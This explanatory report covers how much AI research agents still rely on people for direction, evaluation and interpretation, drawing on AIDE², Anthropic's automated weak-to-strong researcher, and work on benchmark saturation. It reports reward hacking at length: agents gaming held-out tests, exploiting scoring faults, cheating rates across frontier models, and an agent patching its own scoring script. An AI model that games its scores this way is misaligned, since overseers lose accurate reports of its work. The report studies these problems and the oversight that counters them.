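# How much AI research systems still depend on people for direction and evaluation

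## What do people still supply to AI research systems?

An AI research system is one or more AI models, and the software around them, that does research work such as proposing, running or analysing experiments. Most now work as agents, in which a model pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a terminal or the web, while surrounding code called a harness manages its tools, memory and search. Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a company where the model Claude writes most of the code and people still choose the goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that staff at the company's own laboratory set the priorities, choose which ideas and results to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

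### The research cycle and its external inputs

Research runs in a cycle. Someone chooses a question, designs an experiment, runs it, scores the outcome, interprets the score, and decides whether to run another experiment, change the question or stop.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a finer breakdown. It divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, modeled on the O\*NET database of American jobs. OpenAI has since used this list to sort its agents' work under the headings Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Scoring has no heading of its own, since test runs fall under Run and the study of experiments under Analyze. But an account of what people supply needs a separate category for scoring, because the choice of what to measure shapes what an agent does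 afterwards.

The three inputs to the cycle that matter most here are direction, evaluation and interpretation. Direction means choosing which questions to study and which lines of work to start, continue or drop. Evaluation means scoring the work, and an evaluator is whatever does the scoring, such as a benchmark, test suite, proof checker, model acting as judge or person. Interpretation means deciding what a result shows, whether to trust it and what follows from it. Any of these is an external input when it comes from outside the AI system.

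In a hypothetical case, a researcher tells an agent to cut the computing time needed to train a small language model (a program that learns to predict text). The researcher provides working code that takes ten hours on one chip to reduce the model's prediction error to a set level, and a script that measures the error on text the model never sees in training. The agent may change anything in the training code and use up to 200 chip-hours. It reports a version that reaches the same error in six hours.

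| Step | What someone had to decide | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Work on training cost, not on accuracy or safety | Researcher |
| Design | Which changes to try, and in what order | Agent |
| Run | How to write the code and rescue crashed runs | Agent |
| Score | Count chip-hours to a fixed error on this particular text | Researcher chose the measure; a clock and a script apply it |
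| Interpret | Whether six hours reflects a better method or a lucky run, and whether the saving would hold for a larger model | Researcher, from the agent's report |
| Decide what next | The next trial inside the project | Agent |
| | Whether to extend the project, drop it or use the result | Researcher |

The agent makes far more decisions than the researcher does, but it works within goals and limits that the researcher set. This arrangement is common. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide to AI-assisted work in mathematics and machine learning, describes a similar one at the highest level of its autonomy scale. The researcher supplies an idea, goals, metrics, constraints and a list of what has already failed, and the agent then runs one experiment after another without waiting for a reply.

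Researchers often call skill at the choices in the table "research taste". It covers picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and a system could be good at one of these and poor at another.

### External does not mean human

The clock in the example is an external evaluator because the agent neither built nor chose it, even though no person watches it time a run. A proof checker, which tests whether every step of a formal proof follows from the rules, is also an external evaluator. So is the automatic evaluator that users supply to AlphaEvolve, Google's agent for discovering algorithms.

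The researcher used judgment earlier, when choosing the text, the error level and the resource to measure. Accurate timing can't correct a poor choice among these. For instance, the agent might tune the model to quirks of the held-out text and reach the target sooner without making training more efficient in general. That would be reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. People therefore remain responsible for the measure even when an automatic evaluator does the scoring.

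Evaluators also differ in reliability. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the research literature, rank them in four tiers. Formal verifiers such as proof checkers rank first because they cannot accept a false proof. Tests and benchmarks rank second because they are reliable but incomplete, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Learned judges, including models that grade other models' work, rank third because their verdicts can be no better than their own competence. A model's confidence in its own answer ranks last. The more reliable evaluators apply to a narrower range of tasks. Chen and colleagues observe that systems improve themselves most convincingly where they have evaluators from the top of the ranking, but they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

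A separate judge that uses the same underlying model as the system it evaluates is not fully independent. The two tend to make the same errors, so the judge may approve the mistakes the system makes most confidently.

There are fewer automatic substitutes for people in setting research direction and interpreting results than in taking measurements. A clock can time a training run, but the recorded time doesn't show whether training cost was the right thing to study.

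### Why people supply an input

A person may supply something that the system could have supplied itself. There are at least three possible reasons for human input, and only one concerns the system's ability.

People may still supply direction or evaluation because the AI system cannot do that job well. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, made this case for direction, arguing that models had trouble keeping up the quality of experiments over several days and often failed altogether to produce interesting hypotheses and research agendas. This judgment concerned the models of early 2026 and needs checking against later ones.

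People may still do some steps because it is less work for them than for an agent. *The Agentic Researcher* gives a couple of minutes as the time needed to set up a project. A researcher who already knows that training costs are using up the budget can say so in one sentence, while an agent would have to investigate to find out. This reason weakens as agents speed up, because the time they spend waiting for a person becomes a larger share of the total. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) expect that pressure, together with competition between companies, to shift more of the remaining human steps to agents.

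People may also keep an input because they want to control it. Pistillo and colleagues divide the work of AI companies into execution, review and decision-making, and find that decision-making is delegated least. Within decision-making, they distinguish direction-setting from authorization, meaning the approval of steps with severe or hard-to-reverse effects, such as an expensive training run or a model release. A company could reserve those approvals for people however good its agents became. OpenAI similarly holds that whether and how to proceed towards automated research should depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choice. The allocation of computing power is a less clear case. Hyperdimensional describes it as a matter of bureaucracy and internal politics, in which colleagues who favor different approaches compete for the same chips. A model with better ideas would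 not by itself resolve that competition.

Records of who decided what don't show which of these reasons applies. In the example, the researcher chose the measure, but the agent might have chosen the same one, or a better one, if asked. Finding out requires letting the system choose and comparing its choice with one a person makes from the same information. The records can also overstate the person's role. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people who approve options an agent has prepared tend to ratify what it proposes, so the agent may in effect have made a decision that a person signed.

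### Well-specified and open-ended tasks

How much people have to supply depends heavily on the task. In a well-specified task, someone has fixed the goal and the measure of success in advance, while in an open-ended task, deciding what counts as success is part of the work. Anthropic illustrates the range with the jobs its staff receive as they gain experience. They are first asked to fix a broken export button, later to investigate why a network slows down under heavy load, and at the most senior level to decide what the team should build next quarter. The researcher in the example could have progressed in the same way, from "cut these ten hours" to "find out why our training costs so much" to "what should the small-model team study next?"

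How well a task is specified is separate from how hard it is. The Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, are very hard, yet a proof checker can determine whether a formal proof of the stated result is correct. Many open-ended tasks, such as choosing a topic for a short internal study, are easy to do passably. Sources also differ in what they call open-ended. Anthropic applies the term to a project in which its agents devised every experiment, although people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. By the definition above, the parts of that project that matter most for evaluation were well specified.

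OpenAI reports that it has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next goal is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

Scales of research autonomy reserve their top level for systems that set their own research goals. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has six levels. At level 3, a system selects and runs experiments to answer a question that someone else defined. The agent in the example is at this level. At level 4, a system forms subsidiary questions within a broad domain, while people still set the high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points. A system identifies important problems for itself only at level 5. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an openly released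 model, likewise distinguishes full from high autonomy by whether the system forms its own objectives. It adds that autonomy is better described task by task than by one grade for a whole workflow. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) gives more attention than the other two to who has the authority to accept a result. At its second level, an AI system may do substantial research labour, even across a whole pipeline, but people still hold that authority.

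### Partial and full recursive self-improvement

These questions matter more when the research is about AI, because the systems produced in one round of research can help with the next. As early as 1964, the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine to surpass human intelligence would set off an "intelligence explosion", as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* recounts.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving AI systems, with each improvement helping to make the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this loop may run through many agents, people, automatic evaluators and machines, with no single program rewriting its own code. *ReSI* (2026), following the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, distinguishes recursive self-improvement, in which each version is better than the last at improving its successors, from self-modification and from improvement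 within a fixed algorithm.

Cutting a training run from ten hours to six improves a product of research, but if nothing more happens, the research process is as efficient as it was before. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes this kind of improvement from turning the research process on itself. If the saving also applies to the model behind the agent, the company can train a better agent on the same budget, and that agent can find the next saving. This loop doesn't have to speed up to meet the definition, and it might not, since each saving could be harder to find than the one before.

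Recursive self-improvement is partial while the loop needs people for direction, evaluation or interpretation, and full when it needs no people. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the partial case by treating the whole research organisation, including its staff, as the thing that improves. In this model, the loop can be largely closed while many people still work inside it, if they check and absorb the agents' contributions efficiently. Jack Clark, who heads the Anthropic Institute, described the full case in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) as someone telling a system to make a better version of itself and the system doing so with no further help. He noted that, until now, people outside the technology have had to come up with the ideas that went back into it.

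Sources use the terms differently. Anthropic mostly reserves "recursive self-improvement" for the full case, and treats a future in which people still set directions and judge results as a separate scenario of compounding efficiency. Human involvement also doesn't prove that a system needs people, since a company might keep human approval over a loop that could run without it. For this reason, Pistillo and colleagues count the handover of research to agents as complete only when agents have both the capability and the authority.

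### Where published systems fall

Chen and colleagues offer the broadest view of how far research systems have moved in this direction. They gathered 1,250 papers from 2024 to July 2026, about three quarters of them from 2026, and sorted them first by what each system improves.

| What the system improves | Typical work | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use | Revising answers; rewriting its own prompts, tools and memory | 393 | 31% |
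| Its training | Producing the data or rewards that update the model | 340 | 27% |
| Its evaluator | Building better judges, verifiers and rubrics | 318 | 25% |
| The research process | Proposing hypotheses, running experiments, discovering algorithms | 139 | 11% |
| None (theory, limits and safety) | Asking when self-improvement can continue | 60 | 5% |

Their second axis is who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test or a proof checker scores the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what goes into use. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the papers belong in the human-on-the-loop group, as would the agent with the clock. Closed loops are rare in every category.

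Chen and colleagues also distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which it also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement. This distinction is separate from the one between partial and full. An agent scored by a clock could run unattended for months and still be bounded. Almost all of the surveyed work is bounded, and almost none of it involves the closed loop that the survey treats as most consequential, in which a system rewrites its own definition of "better".

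The counts need careful interpretation because the search terms shaped the proportions, and 379 of the papers came from a second search for topics the first had under-covered, including evaluators. One person made the classifications and corrections. The survey covers work inside the leading companies only where they publish it, so it probably misses the most advanced systems. Chen and colleagues also suggest that researchers favour problems with easy automatic checks because such experiments are quick to run and publish. If so, the large size of the middle group partly reflects what is convenient to study.

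Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the grid has a larger gap, because both axes assume the objective is already set. A system can therefore count as a closed loop even if people supply all of its direction. Their nearest example of full closure, A-Evolve-Training, ran the later stages of a language model's training for several weeks with no human in the loop, but people had fixed its objective and the space it could search. For this reason, Chen and colleagues split direction into two parts. The first is judging whether a proposed line of research is sound, which resembles evaluation, and researchers can build tests for it. The second is coming up with the candidate questions and noticing when a question that still scores well is no longer worth answering. This has to happen before any evaluator has something to score.

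## How do AI systems improve against a measure that people built?

Once someone has built an evaluator, an AI system can improve its work by trial and error. The system proposes a change, the evaluator scores the result, and the system keeps the change if the score is the best so far, then tries again. Nobody has to watch each round, so the loop can run for days. But people have to make some decisions before it starts, including what the system may change, what counts as better and how many resources each attempt may use.

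Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) is about the simplest example of such a system. An agent repeatedly edits one piece of code and keeps each edit that improves a validation metric, a score on data set aside from training. A person sets the metric. AlphaEvolve (2025) works on a population of programs, so it can return to an approach that a search that kept only one program would have discarded. Its users set the evaluator for each problem.

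The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the loop to the agents' own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Such proofs are rarely practical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests. It keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite themselves and scores them on software engineering. Its designers fixed that measure. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* points out that performance on software engineering serves as a proxy for the ability to improve an agent, which assumes that the two go together.

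### The two loops of AIDE²

AIDE², which the company Weco AI presented in September 2026, scores agents directly on AI research tasks instead of using that proxy. It runs one improvement loop inside another.

In the inner loop, a research agent works on a single task, such as training a model to predict something from a dataset. It starts from existing code, edits it, runs it and sees a public score. It repeats this until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, which covers both the language model's output and running the programs. The agent then chooses one solution to submit, and the system scores it on private data the agent never saw.

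The outer loop improves the research agent's harness, which here controls which attempt to build on, what the model reads before each step and which solution to hand in. A separate agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the best one. The new version attempts every task and receives a grade. The language models stay the same throughout, with Gemini 3 Flash in the inner loop and Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer one.

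The grade of an agent *a* is the average of its private scores:

g(a) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T

Here T is the number of tasks, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the private scores of the agent's submitted solutions, each averaged over several independent attempts. The tasks come from three families: training machine-learning models, writing heuristics for combinatorial problems like those in programming contests, and improving the harnesses of other agents. A fixed rule, which no agent can edit, selects the agent with the highest g(a) so far as the starting point for the next rewrite.

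Suppose there were only three tasks and the best agent so far had a grade of 0.75. A rewrite with private scores of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.78 would average 0.76 and replace it. A rewrite that averaged 0.74 would be dropped, even if it raised the public score on all three tasks.

About a quarter of the rewrites that were graded and lost had beaten the reigning agent on the public score, so a loop that relied on that score would have selected them. The fixed budget also prevents a new agent from winning by spending more money than the old one.

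### Eight days of rewriting

Weco's researchers started the outer loop from a deliberately simple agent, AIDE₀. Over eight days the loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Under the same grading, the research agent Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two more complete runs also produced gains, but one kept only two rewrites and the other only four.

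Anyone who builds agents would recognise the changes. AIDE₀ always worked on its highest-scoring attempt, so nearly all its solutions to a problem could descend from one early draft. The final agent, AIDE₈₅, named after the step that produced it, divides its effort among five strategies that range from cautious edits to aggressive rewrites. It favours strategies that have scored well but still tries the others, and every five steps it tries the leading solution under a different strategy. It also gives the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the complete history. By the end of a run, this made the typical prompt 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, which left more of the budget for new attempts.

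One rule the loop added was supposed to stop the agent from submitting a solution that scored high by luck, but when the researchers replayed it over the outside tests, it never changed which solution the agent submitted. The researchers say that the discovered agents are hard to interpret and that they don't know which components produce the gains.

Luck also affects the outer loop. The seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by an average of about 0.011 each, and the researchers treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs. Some of the accepted rewrites may therefore have been no better than what they replaced. The top agent's grade is also probably too high, because it was the highest of a hundred noisy grades.

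### Results on outside benchmarks

For this reason, the more informative results come from four benchmarks that had no influence on which rewrites were kept. ALE-Bench uses optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench uses machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench uses tasks in realistic research code. In the fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, agents improve the core of a physics-based weather-forecasting model. The table gives each average with its standard error, which estimates how much the average might vary by chance. Higher is better in every row.

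| Benchmark | Starting agent (AIDE₀) | Best after 50 steps (AIDE₄₇) | Final agent (AIDE₈₅) | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

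The final agent clearly improved on its starting point, but its lead over the human-built agent is less consistent. The two are tied on FML-Bench, and the difference on MLE-Bench is about what chance could produce. The lead is large on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent was a weak comparison there because it did no better than AIDE₀.

The weather result is the most surprising, because none of the tasks that guided the rewriting resembled weather forecasting. Both discovered agents found the same family of changes to the model's numerical methods on all three attempts, while the other two agents each came close at most once. But one task with three attempts can't show how often the gains would carry over to an unfamiliar field.

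A better harness can sometimes make up for a weaker model. With a budget of $20 per run, the inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash inside AIDE₈₅ scored 1858 on ALE-Bench, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 inside AIDE₀ scored 1796. On MLE-Bench, though, Fable 5 gained almost nothing from AIDE₈₅, which suggests that harness improvements may not always add to improvements in the models.

### Did the improved agents become better at improving agents?

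Weco's human-built agent wrote all 99 rewrites in the eight-day run. The loop was recursive in that each accepted rewrite became the code that the next one edited, but the improved agents never took over the rewriting. For the gains to speed up further gains, a discovered agent has to be better at improving agents than the agent that discovered it.

Weco's researchers tested this directly in what they call an ignition test. They put AIDE₄₇ in charge of the outer loop for three 50-step runs and the human-built agent in charge for three more, all starting from the same code. The average final grades were 0.780 for AIDE₄₇ and 0.782 for the human-built agent. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final level after roughly 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-built agent, which might mean that AIDE₄₇ needs fewer attempts. The researchers call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs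 and the results varied a lot between runs. They say a decisive test would cost too much.

So the experiment leaves open whether this loop would accelerate. It does show that the loop can replace some human engineering. People used to design search policies and memory systems by hand, and here they didn't. They still supplied:

- the aim of making research agents more efficient
- the tasks, together with their public and private scores
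- the budget for each task
- the formula for g(a) and the rule that keeps the highest grade
- the starting agent, the agent that wrote the rewrites and both language models

The researchers also chose the outside benchmarks and interpreted the results. They have a commercial interest in such systems, since Weco builds a research agent and uses it in production.

The agents did change one thing that people had supplied, the scoring script for one task. The script crashed on all of its test cases whenever a single case failed, and AIDE₈₅ included a patch that prevented this. The repair was sensible, and the researchers note that the loop fixed the fault when it might have exploited it. But the patch also means that an agent's code could affect how its own work was scored. Whether agents can design good evaluators from scratch is a separate question.

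### A fixed test of speeding up training code

AIDE² compares agents while holding the model constant. Anthropic instead compares models by giving each new Claude model the same task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made training code run about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

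As Anthropic points out, the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the original code has, and heavily optimised production code has much less. These figures therefore don't mean that the company trains its large models 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more useful, because they were all tested on the same code with the same checks. The comparison with people is rougher, because it covers only what one person achieves in a working day, and nobody reports how far a team could get in a month.

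Even so, the rise from 3 to 52 in eleven months is hard to dismiss. By spring 2026, Claude far surpassed a day's human work on a task that had a clear goal, gave quick feedback and was scored by time. But someone at Anthropic had chosen speed as the goal and written the checks that define a correct result.

### An automated researcher for weak-to-strong supervision

The speed test is mostly an engineering task. In April 2026 Anthropic published a more ambitious experiment, in which agents had to come up with their own methods for working on an open problem in AI safety.

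The problem is weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model supplies the training signal for a stronger one. Researchers study it as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. If the stronger model only copies the weaker one, it reproduces the weaker model's mistakes. Researchers hope it can instead use the imperfect signal to draw out what it has already learned and outperform the weaker model.

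Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success as the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%. If the strong model scores 75% after training on the teacher's answers, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75 of the gap. A value of 0 means no improvement on the teacher, and 1 means that training on the teacher's answers worked as well as training on correct ones.

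To set a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset in which the model judges which of two chat replies people would prefer. Their best method recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings and code. After a combined 800 hours, their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap. The work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

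The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is partly due to a difference in effort. Two people working ordinary days for a week put in about 110 hours, and they were adapting existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Still, the agents succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. A laboratory could easily afford the agents' extra time at $22 an hour.

#### What the researchers supplied

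The researchers contributed more than a one-line instruction. They chose the problem, the two models, the datasets and the measure. They picked the problem because it suits automation. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes it as unusual among alignment problems in having a single objective measure of success. The researchers also put a lot of work into making the datasets hard to game, but this worked well enough only for the chat data, so they kept the mathematics and coding datasets for later checks.

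According to Anthropic's later essay on AI building itself, people set the project's direction and provided the evaluator. The essay nonetheless calls direction-setting their only meaningful role, which understates the evaluator's importance. Without a trustworthy way to score each attempt, the agents could not have reliably told which attempts were improvements.

The experiment also shows roughly how much direction the agents needed. In the main version, each agent received a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as trying tools for examining a model's internal workings or considering giving some training examples more weight. Without these hints, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though their result was still almost three times the human baseline. More detailed guidance made things worse. A fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding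 and testing stopped the agents from trying a small experiment before committing to a large one. A large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also did badly, as many of them sounded reasonable but failed in practice.

Most of the human effort went into building the evaluator. The hints were few and vague, and it isn't obvious that they had to come from a person.

#### How well the methods transferred

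The researchers then tested two of the agents' best methods on the mathematics and coding datasets, allowing themselves to adjust settings but not redesign the methods. The top method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, still about double the human baseline for coding. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student perform worse in coding.

A trial at production scale was less successful. The researchers applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training infrastructure and saw an improvement of half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, but in the technical account by Wen and colleagues, it had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the chat data, compared with 0.97 for the leading method. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how the leading method would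 have done. The researchers tested only one idea, and they suspect that their way of eliciting the larger model's judgments was too crude.

As a more general explanation, they also suggest that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given, and the coding results support this. The loop rewarded this behaviour because the score covered two small models and one kind of data, and nothing in it favoured a method that would also work on a model many times larger.

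### When the score rises for the wrong reasons

Exploiting the quirks of a dataset can be a mild form of reward hacking, in which a method works, but only under the conditions of the test. In outright reward hacking, the system gets its score without doing the task at all. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, documented the outright form in models from several developers. The models exploited faults in scoring code or undermined the set-up of a task. When asked, the same models showed that they knew users didn't want this and disavowed it, so misunderstanding was not the cause.

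#### What held-out scoring can and can't do

Repeated search makes any weakness in a score more serious. If 100 candidate methods are equally good and each score includes some random error, the top score will, on average, overstate that method's quality by about two and a half standard deviations of the error. The search selects for luck even when no candidate cheats, and if some do cheat, it will select for that too.

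Held-out data helps because the system can't tune its work to a score it never sees. A candidate that scored well through luck or a quirk of the visible test will probably lose its advantage on fresh data. In AIDE², for example, many of the rejected rewrites did better on the visible test but worse on the held-out data.

Keeping a test private protects less against gaming the more often the test is used. AIDE²'s inner-loop agents never saw their private scores, but the outer loop checked the private grade for every working rewrite, so the four outside benchmarks are stronger evidence than the grade. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the agents could submit their predictions to the held-out test as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test into a second set of practice data. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed around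 ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, they rationed their submissions and the same hacks appeared.

Held-out tests may also add little when the aim is detecting cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy, then compared ways of detecting it and checked them against human review. A language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests improved on it only slightly. This fits with the rest of the evidence if a judge that reads the code can recognise an obvious cheat, while fresh data can expose a result that looks honest but doesn't hold up.

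#### Current rates of cheating

The AI security company Gray Swan publishes the most current comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. As of early December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol was at 1.1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Google's models varied widely, with Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. The highest rates reported in Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

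The spread suggests that cheating isn't an inevitable result of capability, since some of the strongest models cheat least. But every model that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put through its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Those results aren't comparable with Gray Swan's. AISI counted any action that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule, and used an automated monitor to find such actions. Because the monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its rates as lower bounds.

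Even the lowest rates matter for a system that makes many attempts. Gray Swan holds that the target rate should be very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If a research system makes 100 independent attempts, each with an opportunity like those in the tracker, the probability of at least one cheating attempt is about 55% at a rate of 0.8% and over 98% at 4.1%. A rule that keeps the highest score will tend to pick a cheating attempt unless a separate check catches it. Gray Swan's scenarios are not research projects, so the real rates in a research loop could be higher or lower, but selecting for the highest score would still favor cheating attempts over honest ones.

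AIDE² measured reward hacking in research agents. Weco's researchers asked agents to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips, a kind of work that had not been used in the rewriting. The agents could see how fast each program ran on its own. The researchers then put the programs into real training runs and counted a case as reward hacking if a program that had been faster on its own lost more than half of its speedup or crashed. The rate fell from 55% for AIDE₀ to 39% for AIDE₄₇ and 32% for AIDE₈₅. The human-built agent's rate was 39%.

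This definition counts both deliberate cheating and honest work that didn't carry over, which is one reason the numbers are so much higher than most of Gray Swan's. The test covers only 38 combinations of program and training run, so the fall amounts to about nine cases. The fall is still encouraging, because a loop that selects for high scores could easily have produced agents that were better at inflating them. The private grade may have helped, and so may AIDE₈₅'s reminder in every coding prompt that a hidden test will decide the score. The researchers didn't establish which change caused the fall.

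In Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, people still had to find the ways the agents gamed the score. The researchers had removed the correct answers from the agents' workspaces and tried to close off shortcuts in the data. The agents still gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, and they found new ones when the researchers patched the set-up. Anthropic detected and disqualified those entries. Wen and colleagues conclude that methods from such agents need testing on entirely separate datasets. They expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without gaming them.

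## Can AI systems build their own evaluations?

Evaluation design could become the bottleneck in any self-improving loop that runs long enough, not only in alignment research. Over several generations of models, the loop will outgrow its evaluators and need new ones. If people have to build them, the loop can only run as fast as people can do so.

### Why evaluations wear out

A benchmark saturates when systems get nearly everything on it right, leaving their scores too close together to show which system is better. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), a paper on automated model training, cites a survey in which nearly half of the benchmarks had saturated.

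METR has had this problem with its best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model is expected to complete half the time. In January 2026 METR enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Even then, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), few tasks were left that the latest models couldn't do. In May it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was already at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR said in 2026 that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder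 to measure.

Good evaluations also take a lot of time and money. A time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, and METR needs at least one to two weeks to complete them, repair broken tasks and have people review suspicious results. Making new tasks takes far more time and money. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that measuring how long people take on 50 new 32-hour tasks would require over 3,200 hours of work and more than a million dollars. The essay warns that models could saturate such a benchmark before its builders finish it. A loop that produces a new version every day would need evaluations that are much faster and cheaper.

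A benchmark can also stop tracking what people care about while its scores are still rising. SWE-bench Verified scores agents on fixing faults in real software projects and counts a fix as correct if it passes the tests. A March 2026 entry in METR's informal research *Notes* reported that the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing fixes. Cheating causes a similar problem. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither number a robust measurement.

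Human judgment tends to replace automatic tests once models saturate them. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous ability. To decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

### A test of agents as evaluation designers

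*EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct test of whether agents could do this work in place of people. It had nine agents each build a cheap evaluator that would score and rank AI models as established benchmarks do. Human researchers already do this when a benchmark is too costly to run repeatedly, by picking a representative subset of its questions or writing a cheaper substitute.

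Each agent had to cover coding, professional work and reasoning. It received descriptions of the benchmarks it was supposed to match (the targets), along with sample tasks, grading materials and some published scores. It could also test draft questions on four AI models. It had three hours, $100 for its own thinking and tool use, and another $100 for testing. It had to submit at least 100 questions, code to grade the answers, and fixed weights for combining the grades into one score per area. It could borrow questions, write new ones or do both.

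After that, the agent could make no more changes. Zhang and colleagues ran the frozen evaluator on thirteen models, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to small openly released ones such as Gemma 4 31B, and compared its scores with published results on fourteen targets. They had withheld nine of the models and eight of the targets from the agent.

#### Two measures of agreement

Pairwise agreement is the share of model pairs that the evaluator ranks in the same order as the target does. A tie in the evaluator's scores counts as half, so an evaluator that gives every model the same score gets 50%.

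Score agreement also depends on whether the numbers themselves match. If *x* stands for the evaluator's scores and *y* for the target's, it is

score agreement = 100 × 2 Cov(x, y) / [Var(x) + Var(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²]

Cov(x, y) measures how much the two sets of scores rise and fall together, and Var measures how spread out each set is. Two identical sets of scores give 100, and an evaluator that gives every model the same score gets 0.

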